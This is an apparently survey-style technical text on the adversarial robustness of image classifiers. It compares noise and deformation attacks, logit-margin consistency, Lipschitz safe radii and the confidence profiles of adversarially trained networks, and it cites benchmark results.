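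Training ResNet-50 on ℓ∞ attacks lowered the success rate of the ℓ∞ attack from 100% to 29%, but that of the elastic attack only from 94% to 78%. Robustness to additive perturbations therefore carried over only weakly to deformations here. CutMix, which pastes patches of one training picture into another, did as well against the elastic attack (a 77% success rate) without using adversarial examples, and its clean accuracy was 24 points higher than with adversarial training.

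ConvNeXt-V2-huge misclassifies every image under ℓ∞ noise, but under the elastic attack it is right almost twice as often as the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base. Ranking the two networks by their ℓ∞ results alone would therefore give the wrong order for deformations. The networks also differ in size, version and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show that adversarial training harms robustness to deformations.

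### When are two sizes comparable?

A noise limit of 8/255 and a displacement limit of 2 pixels have no common unit. To judge whether noise or deformation is more dangerous, one has to choose which sizes to compare, and that choice can determine the answer.

One method relies on human judgement. Kaufmann and colleagues used a human study to check that their medium-sized attacks leave pictures recognisable, which rules out attacks that change the correct answer. However, a dog can still look like a dog after either a slight or a heavy deformation, so two types of attack that both leave pictures recognisable aren't necessarily equally strong.

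Another method uses the accuracy of networks trained against each attack. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in an earlier version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, worked as follows:

1. For one type of attack, train several networks against it, each up to a different maximum size.
2. Attack all of these networks at one size and record the best accuracy. This measures how well adversarial training can cope with that attack at that size.
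3. Repeat for sizes that double each time, from one that barely lowers accuracy to one that leaves less than 25% or produces pictures that confuse people.
4. Choose the six sizes whose best accuracies lie closest to those for six ℓ∞ sizes.

For ImageNet pictures in 100 classes, the chosen sizes were:

| ℓ∞ size | Best accuracy | Elastic size | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 84.6% | 0.25 | 85.9% |
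| 2/255 | 82.1% | 0.5 | 83.2% |
| 4/255 | 76.2% | 2 | 78.1% |
| 8/255 | 66.9% | 4 | 75.6% |
| 16/255 | 40.1% | 8 | 57.0% |
| 32/255 | 12.9% | 16 | 22.5% |

The match is rough, but it shows how much the choice of sizes matters. Noise looks harder to resist than deformation when the limits are 8/255 for noise and 2 for deformation (66.9% against 78.1%), but deformation looks much harder when they are 4/255 and 8 (57.0% against 76.2%).

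A network's score for one type is then

score = 100 × (sum of its six accuracies) / (sum of the six best accuracies)

The best accuracies for the elastic attack add up to 402.3. A network with accuracies of 80%, 75%, 60%, 40%, 15% and 0%, which add up to 270, would therefore score 100 × 270 / 402.3, or about 67.

The choice of perturbation sizes can also reverse a conclusion about transfer. The earlier version of the paper describes a network trained on large ℓ2 perturbations that seemed to defend well against small elastic deformations, but tests with large ones showed that its robustness to ℓ2 noise had not carried over. In their transfer study, Kang and colleagues deliberately cut their size ranges unevenly and found that this made the elastic and ℓ1 attacks look stronger than they did over the full ranges. They drew only conclusions that hold however the sizes of two perturbation types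 are matched, such as that elastic training lowered accuracy under all the other attacks.

Matching by trained accuracy also has a weakness, because it makes an attack look strong whenever training against it works badly. On MNIST-A, for example, the ADef-trained copy has a robust accuracy of only 45% against ADef at 3 pixels, which would make ADef look very strong. The PGD-trained copy has 92% under the same attack, so most of ADef's apparent strength comes from the training method.

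An evaluator with a particular use in mind can base each limit on that use instead of matching the limits to each other. Suppose an app reads identity cards, accepts photographs up to 10° askew and rejects any file that someone has edited. Its limits are 10° of rotation and no added noise, which need not be equally hard to withstand. Attack success rates at these limits measure the risk to this app, but they don't show which type of perturbation is more dangerous in general.

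### Does resistance to noise make rotations more harmful?

Tramèr and Boneh prove that robustness to ℓ∞ noise and robustness to rotations and shifts are nearly incompatible in a version of their artificial task. Each input has one strong value, close to the label (+1 or −1), and thousands of weak, noisy values. They arrange the values in a grid, like pixels, so that inputs can be rotated and shifted. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction can put the strong value in any of 49 positions.

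A classifier that reads the strong value at its usual position resists ℓ∞ noise, but it fails when a shift moves that value elsewhere. The value is then hard to locate because the surrounding noise is just as large. Another classifier could ignore all 49 positions and sum the remaining weak values, whose order doesn't matter. It would withstand any such shift, but small ℓ∞ noise could make it wrong almost every time, as in the original task.

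Real pictures have more structure than this grid. In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) tested the trade-off on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. They distinguished local deformations, which use a dense displacement field like stAdv's, from global ones, which use six parameters to rotate, shift, scale or slant the whole picture. The percentages are accuracies averaged over several attack strengths.

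| Dataset | Training | Added noise | Local deformation | Global deformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 29.4% | 14.4% | 16.7% |
| MNIST | PGD | 98.4% | 38.2% | 12.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.8% | 9.3% | 57.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 70.2% | 72.3% | 18.9% |
| Caltech-256 | Ordinary | 4.7% | 34.6% | 49.7% |
| Caltech-256 | PGD | 82.4% | 88.0% | 21.7% |

PGD training raised accuracy under local deformations on all three datasets and lowered it under global ones. Sun and colleagues explain this with saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a network's output. Networks trained on noise or local deformations respond mostly to pixels around an object's outline, whereas networks trained on global deformations respond to pixels across the whole image.

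The gain under local deformations fits the ADef results. The loss under global ones is less certain, because Sun and colleagues searched for them with gradients. Engstrom and colleagues found that, on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, gradient search over rotations and shifts finds errors on far fewer pictures than grid search does. The 57.3% in the table is therefore probably far too high, and part of the drop to 18.9% may occur only because gradient search works better on PGD-trained networks. Oddly, training a CIFAR-10 network on local and global deformations together also lowered its accuracy under global ones, to 41.0%, which again suggests that the 57.3% is too high.

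Sun and colleagues argue that an attack combining both kinds of deformation has a smoother loss, which is easier to search. But the scores for global deformations come from attacks that use only the six numbers. On the two photograph datasets, the size limit also let each number change by 1, which is enough to give every pixel the colour of the picture's centre. The attack's strength therefore depended more on the number of search steps than on the limit. A grid search over ordinary rotations and shifts, on the same PGD-trained networks, would test the trade-off better.

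### Training against several types

A network can also train on noise and deformations together. For each picture, the trainer computes the loss under each type of attack and uses either the average or the largest. With losses of 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0, the average is 1.5, and every attack type affects training. Training on the largest uses only the 3.0, so if one attack is too strong, the others can have little effect. Sun and colleagues found that when they increased PGD's budget, training on the largest loss gave almost the same result as training on PGD alone.

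Their own method recalculates the loss weights during training. It chooses weights that make the weighted losses as similar as possible while the weighted adversarial losses add up to a set total. A higher total shifts emphasis from clean accuracy to robustness.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Added noise | Local deformation | Global deformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD only | 70.2% | 72.3% | 18.9% |
| Both kinds of deformation | 12.1% | 83.6% | 41.0% |
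| All types, largest loss | 52.0% | 85.3% | 40.1% |
| All types, average loss | 49.7% | 79.9% | 65.0% |
| All types, adjusted weights | 51.7% | 80.4% | 66.4% |

Compared with PGD training, all three mixtures lose 18 to 21 points under noise and gain under both kinds of deformation. Adjusting the weights improves on simple averaging by at most two points here, but it helped more when Sun and colleagues trained with stronger noise. Clean accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 56.4% for averaging, and accuracy under noise was nearly the same (63.3% against 64.1%).

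Joint training worked less well on ImageNet images. In the earlier version of the ImageNet-UA paper, Kang and colleagues trained networks on either an ℓ∞ or an elastic attack, whichever gave the higher loss. The table compares these networks' scores with those of networks trained on only one attack type. A score of 100 would match the best accuracies in the matching procedure.

| Training sizes (ℓ∞, elastic) | ℓ∞ score, joint | ℓ∞ score, ℓ∞ only | Elastic score, joint | Elastic score, elastic only |
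|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 and 2 | 68 | 72 | 63 | 68 |
| 8/255 and 4 | 35 | 83 | 65 | 81 |
| 16/255 and 8 | 69 | 89 | 43 | 91 |

At the smallest sizes, joint training lowered the score on each type by only four or five points. At larger sizes, the jointly trained networks scored far below the specialised ones on at least one type. The ℓ∞ score of 35 between two scores near 70 suggests that the training was unstable, so these drops don't prove that the two kinds of robustness conflict.

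Ordinary data augmentation can improve robustness to unseen attacks without any training on deformations. Kaufmann and colleagues combined ℓ∞ training at 8/255 with PixMix, which blends training pictures with fractals and other patterns. On the CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark, adding PixMix raised average accuracy under unseen attacks from 41.4% to 47.4% and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%.

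### Average and worst-case scores

Results for several types of attack can be combined in different ways. Suppose a network classifies ten pictures correctly, but misclassifies pictures 1 to 4 when noise is added and pictures 4 to 8 when they are deformed. Its accuracy is 60% under noise and 50% under deformation, so the average is 55% and the worst case is 50%. But the network classifies only pictures 9 and 10 correctly under both attacks, so accuracy falls to 20% if the attacker can choose the type of attack for each picture.

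Average accuracy across attacks also depends on which attacks the evaluator includes. On ImageNet-UA, the ResNet-50 trained on ℓ2 attacks averages 13.9% and the one trained on ℓ∞ attacks 10.0%, and Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline. The whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack, where the ℓ2 network has an accuracy of 39.7% and the ℓ∞ network 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the ℓ∞ network averages slightly more, 10.4% against 10.2%. Under the elastic attack, the two are nearly equal.

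Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, compared average and worst-case scores for 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks. They used nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks per network. The types were three additive norms, colour shifts, stAdv, elastic deformations, two JPEG attacks and attacks with a limit on LPIPS distance. For each attack they calculated

score = 100 × (network's accuracy) / (accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained against that attack)

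The highest average score over all 180 attacks was 67.76. The highest worst-case score, which counts only the attack with the lowest score, was 3.30. These scores are ratios to the ResNet-18's accuracy, expressed as percentages. Since that accuracy can't exceed 100%, a score of 3.30 means an accuracy of at most 3.3%. A program that answered "cat" for every CIFAR-10 picture would be useless as a classifier, but it would be right 10% of the time under any attack. Its worst-case score would therefore be at least 10, higher than that of any of the 16 networks.

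The two rankings also have different top networks. The network with the best average was trained on three additive norms with extra data and has 88.87% clean accuracy. The one with the best worst-case score was trained on LPIPS-limited attacks and has 72.47% clean accuracy.

The networks were weakest against deformations. Averaged over attack strengths, the highest score was 38.48 on elastic attacks and 50.35 on stAdv. Neither score came from the three networks with the best overall averages. When Dai and colleagues trained networks on LPIPS-limited attacks for longer, the average score generally rose while the worst-case score fell. Elastic deformations were the only attack type for which the worst-case score fell.

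ImageNet-UA's latest version and MultiRobustBench both date from 2023, before the network that leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list appeared. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tested ten older networks from that list with three ℓ∞ attacks, two ℓ2 attacks and one ℓ1 attack. Their average accuracy over the norms was 12.3 points below their ℓ∞ accuracy, and their worst-norm accuracy was 23.5 points below it. Talluri's figures probably understate the problem, because Scionis and colleagues found gaps of more than 50 points between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 accuracy for some networks at the standard limits. Neither study included deformations, which could lower the worst-case results but not raise them.

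## Does a larger logit margin mean a larger distance to misclassification?

Measuring how far an image is from misclassification usually requires an attack, which can take thousands of passes through the network. Computing the logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits, takes one pass. If a larger margin always meant a larger distance to the decision boundary, an evaluator could identify the vulnerable images without attacking any. The relation is exact for a linear classifier with two labels. It holds fairly well for most of the adversarially trained networks that researchers have tested, but fails badly for a few.

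### Linear classifiers

Suppose a classifier multiplies two input values by the weights 3 and 4, adds a constant, and answers "cat" if the resulting score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. With only two labels, the score plays the role of the logit margin. If a picture has a score of 10, the attacker has to lower it by 10, and the smallest perturbation that does so depends on the norm:

- in the ℓ2 norm, (−1.2, −1.6), which has size 2;
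- in the ℓ∞ norm, (−1.43, −1.43), which has size 1.43;
- in the ℓ1 norm, (0, −2.5), which has size 2.5.

The general formula is

distance = score / dual norm of the weights

The dual norm is the largest change in the score that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. It is the ℓ2 norm of the weights (5) for ℓ2 perturbations, their ℓ1 norm (7) for ℓ∞ perturbations, and their ℓ∞ norm (4) for ℓ1 perturbations.

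For this classifier, a picture with twice the score is twice as far from the boundary in every norm, but equal scores from different classifiers can mean different distances. For example, overturning a score of 10 in a second classifier with weights 5 and 0 also takes an ℓ2 perturbation of size 2. The distance is also 2 in ℓ∞ and ℓ1, so the second classifier is more robust than the first in ℓ∞ and less robust in ℓ1.

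With more than two labels, each wrong label has its own boundary. The distance to it is the gap between the predicted label's logit and the wrong label's logit, divided by the dual norm of the difference between their weights. A label other than the runner-up can therefore have the nearest boundary. For example, if the runner-up's logit is 2 behind and the dual norm is 1, its boundary is at distance 2. A third label that is 4 behind, with a dual norm of 4, has its boundary at distance 1. The logit margin is proportional to the distance to the nearest boundary if the dual norm is the same for every pair of labels.

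### A safe radius for deep networks

A deep network's logits don't change at a constant rate, so its logit margin can't give the exact distance. A limit on the rate does give a safe distance. Suppose that no logit changes by more than L per unit of distance in the input (L is known as a Lipschitz constant). At distance d, the winning logit has fallen by at most L × d and any other logit has risen by at most L × d. The gap has therefore shrunk by at most 2L × d, and the answer cannot change within

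safe radius = logit margin / (2L)

Logits of 4, 2 and 1 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" give a margin of 2. If L is 5, the answer stays "cat" under every perturbation smaller than 0.2. Khazem (2026) proves a local version in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*. In this version, the limit L only has to hold in a neighbourhood of the picture, and the safe radius can't extend beyond that neighbourhood.

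*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) divides the logit margin by √2 × L for ℓ2 perturbations, because its L limits the Euclidean length of the vector of logit changes. If one logit falls by 1 and another rises by 1, the gap between them closes by 2, while the vector of changes has length √2.

The safe radius is often far smaller than the true distance. One reason is that L is hard to calculate. A quick method is to multiply the limits of the individual layers, but this can give a value far above the true L. For example, suppose the first layer multiplies one value by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has a limit of 10, so the method gives 100. But the two layers together leave the input unchanged, so the true limit is 1.

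Even an exact L describes only the steepest place. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) describes an ideal robust classifier as almost flat over large regions, with sharp changes between them. A picture in the middle of a flat region therefore gets a small safe radius because of a steep slope far away. A limit on the slope near the picture avoids this, but no efficient algorithm can compute it exactly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) estimates it from random samples, which gives up the guarantee because the samples may miss the steepest direction.

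Other researchers build networks whose L is known and small, usually by limiting each layer's L to 1, and train them to have large margins. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018), an early example, describes the result as a compromise between an ordinary network, which is expressive but extremely uneven, and a constant function, which is perfectly robust. One pass through such a network gives a radius within which the answer is guaranteed not to change. Brau and colleagues describe classifiers whose score rises by exactly 1 per unit of distance near the boundary, so the score equals the distance there. Transformers are harder to limit because standard attention layers have no finite L. These guarantees cover only whether the answer changes, so a wrong answer with a large margin is guaranteed to stay wrong within that radius.

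### Why raw margins cannot rank networks

Multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't change any of the network's predictions, but it raises the cat's margin from 2 to 20. It also raises L from 5 to 50, so the safe radius is still 0.2. A network with larger margins than another may therefore just have larger logits.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) measured how large this effect is in practice in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*. For each of about 30 adversarially trained networks, they found the logit margin below which 95% of the vulnerable CIFAR images fell, counting an image as vulnerable if an ℓ∞ perturbation of at most 8/255 changes the network's prediction. That threshold was 11.04 for one ResNet-18 and 1.20 for another, so a margin of 5 would be a warning sign on the first network but very reassuring on the second. The first network was also less robust, with 36.9% robust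 accuracy against 51.1%.

*RDI* (2025) proposes a score for comparing networks that avoids the problem of scale. It measures how widely a network's output vectors scatter around the centre of their class, and how far the class centres lie from their common centre:

RDI = (distance between classes − distance within classes) / the larger of the two

The score is 0.75 for distances of 8 and 2, and also for distances of 80 and 20. It takes about a thirtieth of the time of a PGD test and correlates with attack success rates across ordinary networks such as AlexNet and ResNet-50. However, some attacks in that comparison were weak. On CIFAR-10, PGD was allowed perturbations of up to 0.1 but took only ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move at most a quarter of that distance from its starting point.

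For single pictures, dividing the margin by the network's local sensitivity also removes the scale. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, use

margin slack = logit margin / (ε × dual norm of the margin's gradient)

The slack is the distance from the linear formula, expressed as a multiple of the budget ε. A slack above 1 means that no perturbation within the budget would cause a misclassification if the margin kept falling at its initial rate.

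In a deep network, the rate at which the margin falls changes as the input moves. Huang and colleagues selected pictures that had a slack between 1 and 4 on one vision transformer and whose margin fell about as much as the gradient predicted after ten steps of PGD. Of the pictures for which a single step produced nearly the whole drop, 91.7% withstood 200 steps, compared with only 33.3% of those for which a single step fell well short and later steps made up the difference by changing direction. Pictures with similar slack can thus have very different chances of surviving a stronger attack.

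### Margin consistency

To find the pictures on which one network is vulnerable, an evaluator only needs to rank them correctly by input margin, the distance to misclassification. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if, for every two pictures, the one with the smaller input margin also has the smaller logit margin.

They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every budget, a detector can separate the vulnerable pictures from the robust ones without error using a logit-margin threshold.

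The eight correctly classified pictures from the first section illustrate the proof. Their input margins, in units of 1/255, are in the first row, and the logit margins are invented:

| Input margin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 5.2 |

With a budget of 8/255, the first five pictures are vulnerable. The largest logit margin among them is 2.4, and because the order is the same in both rows, a threshold of 2.4 flags exactly these five. A perfect threshold can be found the same way for any budget. If the values 2.4 and 3.0 were swapped, a threshold that flags the picture at distance 7 would have to be at least 3.0, so it would also flag the picture at distance 9, which is robust. Any pair in the wrong order rules out a perfect threshold at some budget.

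Real networks are only approximately consistent, and Ngnawé and colleagues use Kendall's rank correlation to measure how consistent they are. This correlation is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. After the swap, 27 of the 28 pairs agree, so the correlation is (27 − 1)/28, or 0.93. A correlation of 0 means that half the pairs agree, as they would by chance.

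To estimate the input margins, they ran FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, on all 10,000 test images with no limit on the perturbation. An attack can only overestimate these distances. As a check, they compared the share of correctly classified images whose estimated distance exceeded 8/255 to AutoAttack's robust accuracy at that budget. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100, though these averages could hide larger errors on a few networks.

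The tests covered 19 networks on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, all adversarially trained. Leaving out two CIFAR-10 networks, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.86, which means that between 84% and 93% of pairs were in the right order. Here are seven of the CIFAR-10 networks, with the detection results at 8/255:

| Network | Rank correlation | AUROC | False alarms | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
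| AD10 | 0.82 | 97.9% | 13.3% | 51.1% |
| PA20 | 0.78 | 97.7% | 14.4% | 61.0% |
| MD0 | 0.75 | 95.4% | 23.2% | 36.9% |
| WA80 | 0.74 | 96.8% | 17.6% | 67.3% |
| MR0 | 0.68 | 93.0% | 29.8% | 39.1% |
| XU80 | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83.4% | 63.9% |
| DI0 | 0.28 | 67.5% | 82.6% | 41.4% |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable picture has a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen robust one, so guessing would give 50%. The false-alarm column gives the share of robust pictures that the detector flags when its threshold is high enough to catch 95% of the vulnerable ones.

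A detector with an AUROC of 97% can still raise many false alarms. If 4,000 of 10,000 pictures are vulnerable and the detector has WA80's false-alarm rate, it flags 3,800 vulnerable pictures and 1,056 robust ones, and it misses 200 vulnerable ones. That is too inaccurate to certify any single picture, but good enough to choose which pictures to attack thoroughly or verify formally, a use that Ngnawé and colleagues suggest. It also lets an evaluator estimate robust accuracy after attacking only a few hundred pictures.

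The relation also held in other settings. For ten CIFAR-10 networks trained on ℓ2 attacks, the correlation between logit margin and ℓ2 distance ranged from 0.66 to 0.80. For five ImageNet networks, tested on 1,000 images, correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.78. Ngnawé and colleagues did not apply the method to undefended networks, where nearly every image is vulnerable at the usual perturbation budgets and there are few robust images to distinguish from vulnerable ones.

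### Where the relation fails

XU80 and DI0 are the two exceptions. XU80 is more robust than most of the other networks, so a network can rank high on a leaderboard even if its logit margins are uninformative. Many of XU80's vulnerable images must have large logit margins, because a threshold that flags 95% of them also flags 83% of the robust images.

Both networks come from training methods designed to enlarge input margins directly. That may be part of the explanation but can't be all of it, because the ℓ2 version of DI0 has a correlation of 0.66 and an AUROC of 95.9%.

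The last layer does not explain the weak correlations either. It is a linear classifier on features, the numbers computed by the earlier layers, so the linear formula gives the exact distance to the boundary in feature space. When Ngnawé and colleagues replaced the logit margin with this distance, DI0's correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.32, and XU80's from 0.43 to 0.45.

The features still contained much of the missing information. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small second network to predict input margins from the features, using 5,000 training images whose margins they had measured with an attack. The predicted order correlated with the true order at 0.57 for DI0 and 0.62 for XU80, and XU80's false-alarm rate fell from 83% to 33%. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (2023) had reported that a trained detector beats scores based on a network's uncertainty, especially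 at finding robust samples.

A limit on L would not have prevented these failures. It keeps the logit margin at or below a fixed multiple of the distance, but it sets no minimum margin for a given distance. Suppose the margin can shrink by at most 1 per unit of distance. Picture A has a margin of 1 and is at distance 5 from the boundary, because the margin hardly changes for most of the way. Picture B has a margin of 2 that shrinks at the full rate, so its distance is 2. Both satisfy the limit, but B has the larger margin and the smaller distance.

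Consistency requires the logit margin to shrink at a similar rate for all pictures. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that this happens when the layers before the last one preserve distances near each picture, up to a common factor, at least in the direction of the boundary. In line with this, they found that the distance between the features of a picture and those of its nearest adversarial example correlates with both the input margin and the logit margin. They warn that very long training could destroy the relation, because it pulls the features of all pictures in a class towards a single point.

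### Later uses and tests

*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) lists the logit margin as a common score for choosing which pictures to include in adversarial training. Errors matter little for this use, since a badly chosen picture only wastes some computation.

Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, applied the idea to microscope slides of lung tumours. They report rank correlations between feature-space margins and logit margins of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation. The linear last layer makes such agreement likely in any network. These correlations don't show that the logit margin predicts how much a slide must change to alter the diagnosis.

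Khazem trained networks to have large margins and stable outputs, and compared the margin with sensitivity, estimated as the average change in the logits under random noise. Random noise is far less harmful than a deliberate perturbation of the same size, so dividing the margin by this average does not give a radius within which no perturbation can change the classification. Khazem accordingly claims robustness to common corruptions such as blur and makes no claim about attacks.

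### Can an attacker fool a margin-based detector?

If margin consistency held for every possible picture, a detector that flags small logit margins would also flag every adversarial example within the attack budget. Suppose an attacker changes a picture by at most 8/255 and obtains a new label. The original picture, which has the old label, lies within 8/255 of the altered one, so the altered picture is itself vulnerable at that budget and would be flagged.

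The measured correlations, however, come from ordinary test pictures, and an attacker can search for exceptions. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the adversarial examples from FAB had very small logit margins. On the network CU80, for example, 99% of them were below 1.32, while the detection threshold was 2.02. Such small margins are expected, because FAB looks for the nearest point across the boundary, where the top two logits are almost equal. An attacker who knew about the detector would continue past the boundary and use the rest of the budget to raise the wrong label's margin above the threshold. Ngnawé and colleagues leave such adaptive attacks to future work, so their detection rates measure how well the margin sorts unaltered pictures, not how well it performs as a defence.

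Knowing a network's L gives firmer protection. If a picture's logit margin exceeds 2L × ε, the network gives every picture within ε of it the same label, so the picture can't be an adversarial example made within that budget. An attacker can't get around this threshold, but it may be so high that most harmless pictures fall below it too.

### Does the margin predict the displacement needed?

For deformations, the linear approximation behind ADef again gives a margin divided by a sensitivity. With α again as the rate at which a pixel's displacement closes the gap between the two logits, the smallest possible value of the largest displacement is roughly

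logit margin / (sum of |α| over all pixels)

In the three-pixel example from the section on deformations, where the gap was 2, this gives the same 0.67 pixels as before.

The sensitivity α depends on the picture's edges as well as on the network. If the edges in that example were half as steep, but the gap and the network's response to brightness stayed the same, α would halve and the displacement would double to 1.33 pixels. The distance for added noise would still be 2/7, or 0.29, in the ℓ∞ norm. Deformation cannot change an all-black picture, so it cannot cause a misclassification however small the margin is. This suggests that the logit margin should predict the displacement needed for misclassification less reliably than the noise needed, but none of these studies tested this directly.

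The closest evidence concerns random rotations and shifts. In *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) rotated images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to 3 pixels. They called an image weak if the network classified fewer than 75% of its random variants correctly. They tested three network designs on each of three datasets. Weak images tended to lie closer to other classes in feature space, which agrees with the idea behind margin consistency.

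Confidence was a poor predictor of which images were weak. The table shows results for three detectors for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The recall figures are calculated from the published counts and scores.

| Detector | Flagged pictures that were weak | Weak pictures found |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 86% | about 24% |
| Small network trained on the features | 83% | about 76% |
| Fifteen random rotations and shifts | 95% | about 93% |

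Low confidence reliably indicated that a picture was weak, but many pictures that the network classified correctly and with high confidence were weak too. A higher confidence cutoff would have found more of them but also raised more false alarms. As with DI0 and XU80, a small network trained on the features detected weak pictures much better than the output scores did.

These results don't settle the question for logit margins. Confidence depends on all the logits, not only the top two, and Ngnawé and colleagues found the relation in adversarially trained networks, whereas these networks had no adversarial training. Zhong and colleagues also measured the share of a picture's random variants that are classified correctly. That share can be 99% even when a very small rotation would cause misclassification. A direct test would run ADef without a displacement limit on adversarially trained networks,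 record the smallest successful displacement for each picture, and calculate its rank correlation with the logit margin.

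## How does adversarial training change a classifier's confidence?

A confidence profile is the distribution of a classifier's confidence over a set of pictures, usually split into correct answers, wrong answers and attacked pictures. Researchers plot the confidence in the top label, the logit margin, or the confidence margin, which is the gap between the two highest confidences. For the cat with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the top confidence is 84.4%, the logit margin is 2 and the confidence margin is 73.0 points. An average loses most of this information, since a network with 80% confidence on every picture has the same average as one with 99% on half of them and 61% on the rest.

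Adversarial training usually lowers a classifier's confidence and changes which images it is most confident about. It also tends to make confidence a better guide to which predictions are correct under attack.

### Smaller logits and smaller margins

In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training, then tested them with the first two attacks in AutoAttack. Clean accuracy was 94.5% without adversarial training and 74.0% with it. Accuracy under attack was 0.0% without adversarial training and 41.5% with it.

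The ordinary networks' highest logits were large and spread almost symmetrically around their mean. After adversarial training, most of the highest logits were much smaller, with a long tail of larger values. The logit margins also shrank, with a peak at zero and few values above five. The ordinary networks therefore had larger margins, even though they had no robustness. Within an adversarially trained network, however, images with larger margins withstood the attack more often, in line with the margin consistency described in the previous section.

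The profile also depends on how long training lasts and whether it is measured on training or test images. Late in adversarial training, the highest logits on the training images became large and symmetrically distributed, much like an ordinary network's, while robustness stayed high. On the test images, their distribution remained skewed.

Seguin and colleagues ranked the test pictures of each class by each network's confidence. Between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, 11.8% of pictures moved by more than half the length of the ranking, compared with 1.1% between two adversarially trained networks. For two unrelated rankings, the figure would be about 25%. The adversarially trained networks were most confident about objects on plain backgrounds.

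### Can a network copy robustness from logits?

In distillation, one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Seguin and colleagues trained students on unaltered pictures only, using an adversarially trained network's logits as targets. They then changed the targets to see which part mattered.

| Targets for the student | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
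|---|---|---|
| The teacher's logits | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Highest logit kept, the others shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| The same, with the teacher's wrong answers corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| The teacher's values in an ordinary network's label order | 87.9% | 0.0% |

The third student was given the teacher's confidence on every picture, but not which wrong labels the picture resembled, and it had almost no robustness. The targets in the last row had exactly the robust teacher's margins, yet that student failed on every picture under attack. Robustness comes with small margins here, but training a student to imitate those margins doesn't make it robust. The order of the wrong labels mattered a great deal. Students needed the teacher's top three logits to reach almost 80% of the first student's robustness, and the top seven to reach 99%.

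### When most margins are near zero

Some versions of adversarial training give more weight to images that seem close to the decision boundary. GAIRAT, for example, counts how many steps PGD needs to change the predicted label. With the settings in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022), an image misclassified at the first of ten steps gets a weight of about 1, and one misclassified only at the last step gets about 0.02. MAIL sets the weights from the gap between the confidence in the correct label and the highest confidence in any other label.

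Kanai and colleagues plotted classifiers' margins on attacked CIFAR-10 training images. The margin is the correct label's logit minus the highest other logit, so it is negative when the classifier is wrong. Plain adversarial training produced two peaks, one near zero for hard images and one at large margins for easy images. GAIRAT and MAIL, which give hard images extra weight during training, produced a single sharp peak near zero. The average margin was 3.66 for plain adversarial training, 0.26 for GAIRAT and 0.03 for MAIL. The extra weight did not move the hard images away from the decision boundary, and the easy images lost their large margins.

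These are the accuracies on test pictures for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | PGD on a margin loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 81.6% | 52.5% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| GAIRAT | 78.7% | 62.0% | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| MAIL | 79.5% | 55.0% | 42.1% | 39.6% |
| One-vs-the-rest loss | 81.9% | 50.9% | 51.5% | 49.4% |

GAIRAT looks almost ten points better than plain adversarial training under PGD but is ten points worse under AutoAttack. The implied attack success rates on GAIRAT are 21% under PGD and 52% under AutoAttack, compared with 36% and 41% for plain adversarial training.

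PGD missed the weakness because it follows the gradient of cross-entropy. Kanai and colleagues found that this gradient was unusually small for GAIRAT and MAIL, although the logits themselves could change quickly. A small gradient alone shouldn't stop PGD, which uses only the gradient's signs, so the gradient's direction was probably poor too. Cross-entropy weights each wrong logit by the classifier's confidence in that label. When confidence is spread thinly over many labels, PGD raises many wrong logits a little, although only one has to exceed the correct logit. The third accuracy column supports this explanation, since GAIRAT's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 40.0% when the same 100-step search used a loss that compared the correct logit with a single wrong one.

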